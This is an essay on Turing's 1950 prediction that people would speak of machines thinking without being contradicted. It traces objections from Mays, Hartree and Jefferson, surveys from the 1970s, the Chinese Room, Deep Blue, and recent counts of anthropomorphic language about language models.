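# Turing's 1950 prediction that people would speak of machines thinking without being contradicted

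## What Turing predicted, and who was contradicting him in 1950

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was a British mathematician, a wartime codebreaker and one of the founders of computer science. In October 1950, while working at the University of Manchester's Computing Laboratory, he published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in the philosophy journal *Mind* (Turing, 1950). In it he replaced the question of whether machines can think with one about a parlour game, and made two forecasts for the year 2000. The first was about how well computers would play the game. The second, the usage prediction, was that a person would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

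### The game and the two forecasts

Turing began with a game for three people. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, exchanges typed messages with both, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. This is the imitation game, which most people now call the Turing test. In its usual form, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being. Because the messages are typed, the interrogator can't see or hear the players and has to judge by their answers alone.

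Before section 6 of the paper, Turing explained that it was enough to ask about a single computer because one digital computer, with adequate storage, speed and a suitable programme, can mimic any other. He opens section 6 with his own beliefs.

Turing first predicted that in about fifty years, programmers would be able to make a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. He measured storage in binary digits, so 10⁹ is about 125 megabytes, some six thousand times the capacity he gave for the Manchester machine of the day. The machine would need to mislead interrogators in only three games out of ten, fewer than the five expected if they guessed at random.

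Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing specified "average" interrogators because he expected experts to explain away any intelligence in a machine they understood. With ordinary people as judges, a machine's success would also show that the public's view of machines had changed.

Turing next dismissed his original question, "Can machines think?", as "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Nevertheless, he expected "the use of words and general educated opinion" to change so much by 2000 that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He predicted two changes, one in vocabulary and one in belief, and a consequence for conversation, but gave no method for measuring any of them.

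He offered all this as conjecture, which he said does no harm as long as everyone can tell it from proved fact. Later in the paper he conceded that some of his arguments were only "recitations tending to produce belief", and that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. Gonçalves (2024) notes in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* that readers have paid this passage little attention.

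### The opposition, 1946 to 1952

In 1950 an English speaker could use a dictionary to rebut the statement that machines think, as the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays did in *Can Machines Think?* (1952). Mays wanted to know how people used the words in his own day, and did not dispute a forecast about English in A.D. 2000. Unable to run a Gallup poll, he looked up "machine" in the Oxford English Dictionary. The entry described a set of mechanically moving parts and contrasted it with "a being having life, consciousness and will". On that definition a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms, and Mays granted that the puzzle was in a sense "of our own making". If somebody did build a device that behaved like a person, Mays would rather give it a new label, such as "robot", than change the meaning of the old words. He admitted that a dictionary entry is poor evidence of what people believe,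 but it does show that the standard vocabulary treated machines and minds as opposites.

Newspapers spoke more loosely, and both the term "electronic brain" and objections to it were in print in 1946, four years before Turing's prediction about usage. On 4 November the New Zealand daily *The Press*, in *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), reported a speech in which Admiral Mountbatten spoke of a "revolution of the mind". Three days later *The Times* published a letter from the physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree under a heading that called "electronic brain" a misleading term. Hartree wrote that such machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". On 9 November the *Surrey Comet* still wrote of "Britain's new electronic brain", after talking to Turing himself, in a report reproduced by The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook.

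Hartree kept up the argument in a 1949 book, quoting Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computer had "no pretensions to originate anything". He also warned against applying words like "memory", "choice" and "judgment" to mechanisms. But he left open whether engineers could one day build equipment that would "think for itself", which he thought an exciting question, and Turing said he thoroughly agreed with him on that point. According to Gonçalves in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, they disagreed about what the new machines were for. Hartree stressed fast calculation for physics, logistics and warfare, while Turing stressed their potential to outdo people intellectually.

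Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, objected on other grounds. In his Lister Oration, delivered in London on 9 June 1949, he refused to agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. He also objected to the language, in a line quoted by Mays: "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language." (Valves were the vacuum tubes in early computers.) *The Times* headlined its report "No Mind For Mechanical Man". Turing told the paper that the Manchester research would find out how far the machine "could think for itself". His biographer Andrew Hodges writes in *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, that this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose. Within days, a Catholic priest's letter to *The Times* and an editorial in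 the *British Medical Journal* urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme.

Turing gave his considered answer to Jefferson in the 1950 paper. He argued that if only felt emotion counts as proof of thinking, then nobody can know that anyone else thinks either. People avoid that conclusion through "the polite convention that everyone thinks". His prediction about usage can be read as a bet that they would extend this convention to machines. Mays was not persuaded, arguing that we can know other people's minds indirectly without accepting good conversation as sufficient evidence of a mind.

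The Manchester philosophy department held seminars on "Mind and Machine" between these two exchanges, in October and December 1949. Blum, in *Michael Polanyi*, traces the origin of Turing's paper to the symposium. Rough notes of the October meeting survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, argued that people can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Turing also described a machine that, on reaching a contradiction, goes back over the steps that led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings do this, and Turing replied that mathematicians do.

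The seminars probably shaped the imitation game as well. Turing's preferred test for machines had been chess, but Polanyi dismissed it because its rules can be written down. Jefferson regarded speech as the mark of human intelligence. Gonçalves reads Turing's choice of conversation as a concession to both men.

On 10 January 1952 the BBC recorded a radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), with Turing, Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, and broadcast it twice that month. Turing's mother Sara recalled in her biography of him, reissued as *Alan M. Turing* (2012), that he "vigorously maintained" that the machines could be said to think. Newman mildly supported him, and Jefferson led the objections. A few weeks later, while the police were pursuing him over his homosexuality, Turing wrote to a friend that he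 feared a new syllogism: Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing also said in the 1952 broadcast that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass the unrestricted test, in which the interrogator may ask anything. This does not contradict the fifty years of the game prediction, which required only a 30 per cent rate of error after five minutes. Unless Turing had postponed the usage prediction without saying so, he expected people to accept talk of thinking machines some fifty years before any machine could pass the unrestricted test.

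Nearly all these opponents were professors or lecturers, and several were Turing's colleagues. Nobody had polled the public, but Turing's forecast was about "general educated opinion", so this group is a reasonable though small baseline.

### What sort of change?

The use of words and educated opinion can change separately. Turing writes of a "human computer", meaning a person who does sums by following rules, and a reader today has to work that out because "computer" has come to mean a machine. The word's use changed without anyone discovering anything new about such people. In the case of the Copernican theory, which Turing brings up later in the paper, opinion changed instead. People came to believe that the Earth moves, although "move" kept its meaning.

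If Turing foresaw a change in the meaning of "think", like the change in "computer", then someone who says in 2000 that machines think is not disagreeing with Mays or Jefferson, because the word now covers something else. Mays complained about this kind of shift in meaning at the time. If Turing foresaw a change in belief, like the Copernican one, then the same speaker is contradicting Jefferson, and most educated people have come to agree with the speaker.

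Several scholars lean towards the view that Turing was predicting a change of meaning and trying to bring it about. Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads Turing's paper as an attempt to revise a concept, where most philosophers of the period would have analysed the existing one. On his reading, the imitation game is meant to get readers to imagine a machine conversing well, and so to weaken their conviction that thinking cannot be mechanical. Gonçalves compares the intended change to the way the word "universe" stopped being tied to the Earth, and quotes Turing's friend and former student Robin Gandy, who called the paper "propaganda".

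A different reading starts from a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that how far we regard something as intelligent "is determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, takes this to mean that intelligence resembles colour or beauty, concepts that some philosophers define partly through the responses of normal observers. She proposes that a computer thinks if, in the actual world and in an unrestricted imitation game, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Turing allowed that a thinking machine might play the game badly.

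One can extend the idea from a single interrogator to a whole society. The game captures the reaction of someone who does not know whether a person or a machine is answering, while the usage prediction is about people who know they are discussing a machine. If a settled prejudice in 1950 kept machines from counting as thinkers, whatever they did, then the fading of that prejudice would be part of what makes it true that they think, and Turing's forecast would concern more than how people talk.

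The 1948 passage also contains a reason to doubt the forecast. Turing added that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Two people may therefore judge the same object differently, he wrote, because one of them has found out its rules. Gonçalves links this to the "AI effect", the habit of deciding that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it. Education might therefore make people less willing to say that machines think as easily as it makes them more willing.

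Gonçalves also treats the two forecasts as a single claim, with the usage prediction restating the figures of the game prediction in common language. The text gives this some support, since the two sentences are almost side by side and share a date, and Turing proposed one experiment in support of the view he had stated there. But success in the game would not establish that people had changed how they talk. Interrogators could fail to spot a machine while everyone who heard the result still denied that it thinks, and Mays pointed out that Jefferson could consistently deny this. People could also come to speak of thinking machines before any machine had won a game.

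### The charge of inconsistency

On the first page of the paper Turing refuses to settle his question by looking at how people use "machine" and "think". That would hand the answer to "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll", he says, and Turing calls this absurd. Nine pages later he looks forward to the use of words in 2000. Mark Halpern, in The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* (2006), finds "a glaring contradiction" here. Turing rejects common usage while it is against him, on Halpern's account, and appeals to it once he can imagine it on his side. (Halpern thought it had not in fact come round.)

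The charge runs together two different acts. To forecast what people will say is not to define a word by what they say. A pollster can predict that most voters will call a tax unfair without supposing that the poll makes it unfair. Miłkowski sets out Turing's reasoning in steps that make this easier to see:

- If answering "Can machines think?" requires dictionary definitions, and those definitions report normal use, then a survey should settle the question.
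- A survey should not settle it.
- So answering the question does not require dictionary definitions.

The prediction could still be a guess about what a survey in 2000 would find. Miłkowski adds that people say the sun sets without believing that it goes round the Earth, so how people talk is an unreliable guide even to what they think.

Halpern's objection has more force against the reading on which people's attitudes help to make machines intelligent. If what people say and feel in 2000 helps settle whether machines are intelligent, then what they said and felt in 1950 should have counted too. The best reply draws on Turing's point that his critics were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, most of them ugly and each fit for one narrow purpose. People who have dealt with a capable machine are better placed to judge. This reply is fair, but it relies on their experience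 of machines and gives no independent weight to the words they use.

### Usage, opinion and contradiction

Checking the forecast requires examining usage, educated opinion and contradiction separately. Usage is how often, and in what sense, people apply "think" and other mental verbs (those that normally describe a mind, such as "know" or "understand") to machines. Educated opinion is what informed people say when asked directly whether machines think. Contradiction is whether the plain statement that a machine thinks still draws a predictable objection.

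Four sentences show how the answers can differ. In one of them, "the model" is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on these models.

| Sentence | Is it ordinary speech? | Does the speaker mean it literally? | Who would object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The computer is thinking" (said while waiting) | Yes | No. The speaker means that it is busy. | Nobody |
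| "My phone thinks I am in Paris" | Yes | In part. The phone really does have the wrong location, but few speakers would defend the claim that it holds a belief. | Hardly anyone, unless the talk turns to philosophy |
| "The model thought for forty seconds" | Yes, among people who use chatbots | The forty seconds are literal. Speakers differ over "thought", and many have never considered it. | Critics of the vocabulary, more often in print than in conversation |
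| "Machines think" | No. It sounds like a thesis. | Yes | Anyone who holds, with Jefferson, that thinking requires feeling or consciousness |

Only the statement "machines think" strictly tests Turing's prediction about usage. Nobody corrects a person who says a slow computer is thinking, because nobody takes it as a claim about minds, so the lack of correction is no evidence of what people believe. The remark about the phone is harder to classify. It can be true or false, it tells the listener something useful, and the shortest way to say it uses a mental verb. A speaker will make the remark without hesitation but back away from it if asked whether the phone has beliefs.

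Turing's phrase, to "speak of machines thinking", is loose enough to cover all four sentences, and a lenient judge could count the phone example in his favour. Even that standard would have been hard to meet when Turing began. In 1946, for example, a professor of physics wrote to *The Times* to complain about a nickname.

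## How people spoke and what they believed by 2000

### The surveys

By the early 1970s, researchers in North America were asking the public about computers, but they seldom asked whether computers think. In a nationwide US survey published in 1970, Robert Lee found two beliefs about the computer: that it is a useful instrument, and that it is an autonomous "thinking machine". People who held one belief were no more or less likely to hold the other.

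A Canadian survey came closer to Turing's question. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972), the Social Survey Research Centre's report to the Canadian government, presented the answers of 1,030 people questioned across the country in June 1971. Fourteen per cent agreed that "Computers can think the way humans can," and 77 per cent disagreed. Someone who believed that computers think in their own way could also have disagreed. But only 16 per cent described the computer as an intelligent machine, and fewer than half of those thought it more intelligent than the average person. Far more respondents, about 53 per cent, saw almost no limit to what computers could do, and about 35 per cent agreed that computers could make some important decisions better than people.

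In the Social Survey Research Centre's detailed tables, disagreement with the statement about thinking rises with family income, from 70 per cent below $5,000 a year to 88 per cent at $12,000 or more. Turing's forecast was about educated opinion, and if income is a rough guide to education, educated Canadians were the most likely to disagree. Disagreement was also higher among people who had some contact with computers (81 per cent) than among those who had none (66 per cent). This fits loosely with Turing's 1948 remark that we see less intelligence in things we can explain, but for most of these people "contact" meant receiving a computer-printed bill, which explains very little about how computers work.

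Other surveys of the period dealt with the effects of computers on society. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) and *Time* magazine asked US adults whether computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number, and 54 per cent agreed. About four years later the US magazine *Creative Computing* put the same statement to 300 adults, and 37 per cent agreed. Its *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) gives the full results, including those for 543 young people. The item closest to Turing's question was "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe". Among adults, 73 per cent agreed and 15 per cent disagreed, while among young people 61 per cent agreed and 23 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed probably did not believe that computers think, but those who disagreed may only have meant that a computer, unlike a hammer,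 can be reprogrammed.

In Morrison's Australian survey, published in 1983, people expressed much concern about lost jobs, dehumanisation and the control that computers could have over their lives. People can fear this control without holding any belief about a machine's mind, although the fear resembles the idea of Lee's autonomous machine. The Canadian researchers suspected that people in Canada mainly feared whoever would run the computers.

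In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave his impression that most people believed computers would never "really think", while agreeing that computers do many things a person would have to think to do. The Canadian answers show the same combination of views. None of these surveys dates from near 2000, so the evidence for the year Turing named is indirect and comes from how people talked and what they argued in print.

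### "Our computer fouled up"

People spoke about computers much more freely in everyday conversation than in survey answers. In the late 1970s Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, interviewed people about the computers in their lives. In *Computer as Rorschach* (1980), Turkle describes an airline ticket agent who first described the computer as a passive object under its operators' control, but later in the same conversation spoke of it almost as a person. When the airline could not honour a reservation, the agent told angry customers "Our computer fouled up." She felt that the computer acted on its own, so she could blame it, and that she did not owe it the loyalty she would owe a colleague.

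Turkle attributed such talk to the nature of computers and did not take it as a sign that people believed in machine intelligence. She argued that people can learn more and more about computation without ever being able to define it completely in terms of more familiar things. If she was right, teaching people what computers "really are" would not stop them from talking about computers as if they had minds. But some of the people she met were less settled in their beliefs than this suggests. They denied that intelligent computers could exist outside science fiction, then added that such machines "ought not be allowed to happen".

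Turkle also noticed people describing their own minds in computing terms. Students asked to repeat course material in an exam spoke of "dumping core", and engineers who could not solve a problem were "stuck in a loop". A computer scientist who refused to be interrupted after dinner had to "clear his buffer". If people describe their own thinking in computing terms, saying that a computer thinks may start to sound less odd to them. Turkle wrote that nobody yet knew whether these metaphors were changing how people saw themselves, but she pointed out that academic psychologists had openly used the computer as a model of the mind since the mid-1950s.

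By 2000, people commonly said "it's thinking" about a slow computer. This does not settle whether Turing's prediction came true, because they were speaking figuratively and not claiming that the computer had a mind. Such language also predates his prediction, so it is not evidence of the change he expected. Newspapers were already using the phrase "electronic brain" in 1946.

A figure of speech can nevertheless acquire a literal meaning, as "memory" did. Hartree warned in 1949 against applying that word to mechanisms, but half a century later shops were selling computer memory by the megabyte, and nobody objected. A computer's owner would have said that the machine really had a memory, and might have said how much, but would probably have been reluctant to say that it really thought. Unlike "think", "memory" had acquired a technical sense that people could state and check.

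### The Chinese Room

Some experts said early on that machines think, and they meant it literally. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, wrote in 1958 that there were "now in the world machines that think". Many people debated the question, and by 1963 the philosopher Alan Ross Anderson had counted more than a thousand published papers on whether machines could think.

The most famous objection came from the American philosopher John Searle in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese characters, and he uses an English rulebook to choose which characters to send back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the sheets contain questions and he is sending out answers. The answers read like those of a native speaker, but Searle still understands no Chinese. He argues that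 a computer running the same program also only matches shapes by rule, so it does not understand Chinese either. He concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know what any of the characters meant. Defenders of the reply can insist that his head would now contain an understanding of Chinese that he couldn't access. The two sides disagree about whether that is absurd or merely strange.

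After Searle's argument, anyone who said that machines think could expect to be contradicted, because the argument does not depend on how well a machine performs. Many earlier critics had named something that computers could not do, so a later computer could prove them wrong. Searle grants from the start that the machine's answers are perfect, so no success in the imitation game could count against his argument. People can raise his objection without knowing how a given program works, and a student can explain it in a minute.

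John Searle regarded the brain as a machine, and accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. But most people who said that machines think meant that computers think by virtue of their programs, and Searle denied this.

### A pocket calculator

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing*, Larry Hauser (1993) tries to show that ordinary speech already commits people to the view that machines think. He expects almost everyone to accept that calculating is thinking and that his pocket calculator, which he calls Cal, calculates. From these premises he concludes that Cal thinks, though he admits that most people would deny this.

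Hauser responds to the objection that Cal does not really calculate because it isn't conscious. He argues that nobody can observe consciousness in anyone else, so a person who applied this standard consistently would have to doubt that other people think. Turing had answered Jefferson in much the same way.

Another objection is that Cal's symbols mean something to us but nothing to Cal. Hauser attributes this objection to Searle, but prefers the philosopher Fred Dretske's version, which does not rely on consciousness. On Dretske's account, my word "dog" is about dogs because seeing and hearing real dogs can prompt me to use it, and a computer's symbols lack any such connection. Hauser thinks this account rules out too much, since it would imply that many of the words in Helen Keller's books meant little or nothing to her because she was deaf and blind. It also works badly for numbers, which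 nobody can see or hear. If being able to count things is enough of a connection to numbers, Cal has one, because it can count key presses.

One could also object that a thing with only one ability has no mind to calculate with. In reply, Hauser imagines his laptop running Cal's exact procedure. He argues that it would be odd to say the laptop calculates and Cal does not, merely because the laptop can also do other things.

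These replies are a stronger defense of the claim that Cal calculates than of the claim that calculating is thinking. To support the second claim, Hauser uses "think" broadly, to cover anything with at least one kind of mental state. He says he is not claiming that Cal is conscious or has a self. Someone could accept all of this and still deny that Cal thinks in the sense that mattered to Jefferson.

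Hauser was also contradicted when he presented the argument at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Chicago in April 1991. The computer scientist William Rapaport replied with a paper called "Because Mere Calculating Isn't Thinking". *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reprints the exchange.

### Deep Blue

On 11 May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Among events before 2000, this was a good candidate for making talk of thinking machines uncontroversial, because people had long treated chess as a mark of intellect and Turing had once favoured it as a test for machines.

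Denials that Deep Blue could think had begun in 1996, when it lost to Kasparov but played well enough to worry people. Searle called it "just a hunk of junk" in a *New York Times* report that a Spokane newspaper reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* (1996). Another expert in the report had kept his view of computers but decided that chess did not require thought after all. *Time*'s 1996 cover story *Can Machines Think?* noted that many people doubted Deep Blue was a thinking machine, though nobody doubted its skill at chess. It predicted that the debate would continue even if a computer passed Turing's test.

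After Deep Blue's victory, some critics still denied that computers think. In *Time*'s *How Hard Is Chess* (1997), the computer scientist David Gelernter wrote that Deep Blue no more has a mind than a flowerpot does. He rejected the argument that it must think because it plays chess superbly and no human being can play chess without thinking. The columnist Charles Krauthammer was alarmed and titled his commentary "Be Afraid" (online at the Washington Examiner), but he too wrote of computers, "They do not think. They simply calculate." Hauser's argument depends on there being no such contrast between calculating and thinking.

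IBM apparently also denied that its own computer, Deep Blue, could think. A 1997 message to the academic mailing list Humanist, *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, quoted a description of Deep Blue as less "intelligent" than the stupidest person: "It doesn't think, it reacts." A reply, *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, gave an IBM web address as the source.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, defended Deep Blue in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997). He accepts that it is too narrow to be really intelligent. It cannot recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it has just won. But he concludes that it is "a little bit" intelligent.

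McDermott disagrees with critics who gave a different reason, that Deep Blue only searches blindly through millions of moves. He argues that any real explanation of intelligence will have to break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, just as a single neuron does nothing clever. Grandmasters may feel that they don't search in this way, but they are unaware of most of what their brains do. If a grandmaster's skill came from comparing the position on the board with 10,000 remembered ones, we would call it insight when the right one occurred to the grandmaster, but drudgery if we watched a computer check all 10,000. McDermott concludes that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because its wings don't flap.

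The comparison with aeroplanes is a good reply to anyone who objects only to the computer's method, but a weaker one to Searle or Jefferson. People agree that flying means being in the air, and everyone can see whether an aeroplane is. But critics of thinking machines hold that thinking also requires understanding or feeling, which good chess does not demonstrate.

*The New York Times* printed a shorter version on 14 May under the headline "Yes, Computers Can Think". Days earlier it had run an article headed "Conventional Wisdom Says Machines Cannot Think". McDermott was arguing against the prevailing view, and he opened by remarking on how many people were rushing to deny that Deep Blue was intelligent. In 1997 a professor could tell newspaper readers that a computer thinks, but the claim was still disputed.

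### Had Turing been right?

Some verdicts on Turing from around this time are about his prediction for the imitation game. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest in which programs attempted a limited form of that game. James Moor (2001), in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test*, held that the 2000 contest had disconfirmed the prediction, and he saw no serious competitor coming from AI research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* (2003) says that Turing would surely have been disappointed by how things stood at the end of the century. The entry quotes both of his forecasts, but its evidence for his disappointment is that judges could easily detect the Loebner programs, which leaves open whether people had changed how they talked.

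In *Look who's moving the goal posts now* (2001), Hauser concluded that Turing's prediction about the game had failed, but that his prediction about usage had succeeded in practice. Eight years earlier, Hauser had admitted that most people would deny that a calculator thinks, but he had also observed that everyone speaks as if calculators add and subtract. His favourable verdict on the usage prediction concerns how people spoke, regardless of what they would have said if asked about it.

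Mark Halpern came to the opposite conclusion in The New Atlantis in 2006. He agreed that people describe computers as "trying" or "wanting" to do things, but argued that more and more of them knew they were speaking figuratively, and that educated thinking had therefore moved away from Turing. He wrote that people who hear that "the computer goofed" and lost a hotel reservation will say "thinking machine" only sarcastically. He cited no survey to support these claims.

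Halpern's own quotations show that computer scientists were divided. Simon wanted people to "stop using the future tense when talking about computer intelligence". Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first computers, wrote in 1992 that forty years had brought no tangible progress towards the machine intelligence Turing had in mind. Peter Wegner of Brown University said in 1987 that one could answer either way on whether computers understand. He chose "yes" because it made a more exciting starting point for research, so his answer is hardly evidence that he believed it.

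Two later writers sided with Turing. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire, in *We are passing the Turing test right on schedule* (2016), pointed out that people routinely say a phone thinks you should turn left, or Netflix thinks you will like a film. He also judged Turing's prediction about the imitation game fulfilled, citing a program that fooled 33 per cent of judges in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old boy, and an automated teaching assistant that students took for a person. The philosopher Constantine Sandis wrote in The Conversation in 2017 that the word "think" had loosened so much that people commonly attribute thought to even the most basic machines. Another version of the piece, Sandis and Harper's *The AI of the Beholder*, makes an exception for at least one setting. Sandis treats the change as a choice about definitions, like the decision that Pluto is not a planet, rather than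 a discovery about machines. He also thought the argument had moved from "think" to "understand", now that people were saying Siri understood them.

| Verdict | What it is about | Main evidence | Was Turing right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moor, 2001 | The game prediction | The Loebner contest of 2000 | No |
| Hauser, 2001 | Both predictions | How people treat computers in practice | No on the game, yes on usage |
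| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003 | Mainly the game prediction | Loebner contests | He would have been disappointed |
| Halpern, 2006 | What people literally believe | His own impression of educated people | No |
| Lemire, 2016 | The game prediction and casual usage | Programs that fooled judges and students; remarks about phones and Netflix | Yes on usage; yes on the game, about fifteen years late |
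| Sandis, 2017 | Casual usage | The looser meaning of "think" | Yes |

Halpern disagrees with Lemire and Sandis less than it seems, because they judge the usage prediction by casual talk, while Halpern judges it by literal belief. A person who says that Netflix thinks she will like a film, but who would laugh at the idea that Netflix has a mind, is evidence for all three of them. Sandis's claim that the word "thinks" has loosened also helps explain why Halpern saw no change of belief. If the word has come to mean less, people can say it of a machine without changing their beliefs.

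Lemire and Sandis were also describing 2016 and 2017, when many people carried a phone that gave them directions aloud. Few people had anything similar in 2000, so we cannot assume this evidence applies to Turing's date. Lemire admitted that Turing's prediction was off by about fifteen years and called this an acceptable error, but he said so right after describing the programs that had fooled people, and he gave no date for the change in how people talk.

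Lemire conceded that philosophers would still object to the statement that machines think, and asked who listens to them. He was content to ignore the objection, but Turing had predicted that speakers would not expect one.

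## How people have spoken since large language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, journalists, researchers and users soon had to choose verbs to describe a machine that answered questions in fluent sentences. Halpern, Lemire and Sandis had judged usage from impressions and examples. Researchers have since counted words, but they have counted different things in different kinds of text, so their figures are hard to compare.

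### News and social media

In a study published in 2025, Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University and two colleagues searched by far the largest body of text, the News on the Web database, which holds more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries. They looked for mental verbs paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that they expected to find many such pairings, but the pairings were infrequent.

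Context weakened the case further. The verbs included "needs", "means", "learns" and "understands", but a journalist who writes that AI needs more electricity or means fewer jobs is not describing a mind. Forms of "learn" often appeared with "AI", but the word has a technical sense in computing. Some readers will take it that way, while others will imagine AI learning as a student does. The search covered only two names, so it missed sentences about "the chatbot" or "it".

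In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) distinguish describing a language model as acting from describing it as thinking. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024, and found 1,631 that were mainly about language models. Of these, 742 (45.5 per cent) described the model as doing something, as in "ChatGPT wrote the essay". Only 144 (8.8 per cent of the 1,631) also used explicitly mental wording, and none attributed feelings to a model. The rate varied between outlets but not between regions of the world. Some of the wording was hostile, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters", which describes them as if they had minds in order to insult them. A count of mental wording cannot distinguish such insults from enthusiasm.

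Nguyen and Wischnewski also examined 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject. About 6 per cent used a negation to deny that the model was an agent. This is the closest any figure in these studies comes to measuring contradiction, but it is a poor measure because most of the sentences probably made no claim about a mind that anyone would want to deny, and a writer can object in the next sentence or in a letter to the editor.

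News may also be a bad guide to how people talk. *Tracing the Humanisation of AI* (de Haan, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, compared 3.4 million tweets with 23,000 news articles from 2020 to 2024. The tweets humanised AI, and ChatGPT in particular, markedly more often. Common verbs included "know", "say" and "think", and people who used a gendered pronoun mostly chose a male one. De Haan's category covers autonomy and emotion as well as thought, so the comparison does not isolate mental verbs. As Mackiewicz told Draisey, journalists have style guides and editors, and people on social media generally don't, which would explain the difference. Turing's prediction was about whether speakers would expect to be contradicted, but none of these researchers counted words in spoken conversation.

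The result also depends on whether one counts claims or articles. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had people label every sentence in 49 news articles from mid-2023 and about 600 abstracts from a 2022 conference on computational linguistics. They classed "the model learnt" as ambiguous, and "the model understands", "knows", "says" or "writes" as explicitly humanising. Explicit cases made up 7.3 per cent of the claims in the news articles and 2.9 per cent of those in the abstracts. But 23 of the 49 articles contained at least one, so a regular newspaper reader would have met such language often.

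### Is the language changing?

To see whether usage has changed, one needs the same measurement in different years. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, built one from pronouns. Their program takes a sentence about, say, a model or an algorithm, hides the noun, and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = ln (probability of a human pronoun such as "he" or "she" ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun such as "it").

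A score of zero means the two are equally likely, and a score of 1 means a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, from 2007 to 2023, and to 55,000 in computational linguistics. The average score rose over time in both collections. News headlines about the papers scored higher than the abstracts but showed no significant rise.

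Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, converted the scores into the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. In computational linguistics, this share rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. In a separate collection of computer science papers, it rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024, and among papers on large language models it rose from just over 40 to 48 per cent.

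These scores are only a loose guide to the use of mental verbs. They rise whenever a sentence resembles sentences about people, so "fool" and "win" count as well as "decide". One of the high-scoring examples in Cheng and colleagues' paper says that large language models "don't actually think", so the program counts denials that machines think along with claims that they do. When Shardlow and colleagues compared the scores with their own hand-labelled abstracts, the correlation was only 0.19.

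Shardlow and colleagues also produced the only series here that includes the year 2000. They trained a program on their labels and ran it on 44,870 abstracts in computational linguistics from 1991 to 2023. The predicted level of humanising language rose at every conference they examined. For the years before 2004, however, they had only workshops and smaller conferences, and they had trained the program on English from 2022. The field had also moved from linguistics towards machine learning, which gave authors more systems to describe in this way. The series makes it likely that specialists write about their programs in more human terms than they did in 2000. It doesn't cover anyone else, and none of these studies gives a figure for general English in 2000.

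### "Thinking" as a setting

Developers began using "thinking" for the long intermediate text that so-called reasoning models write before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first of these models, o1, in 2024. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train them. The model receives a problem and produces intermediate text followed by an answer. A separate program checks the answer, and training then makes the sequences that ended in correct answers more likely. Typically nothing checks whether the intermediate text makes sense.

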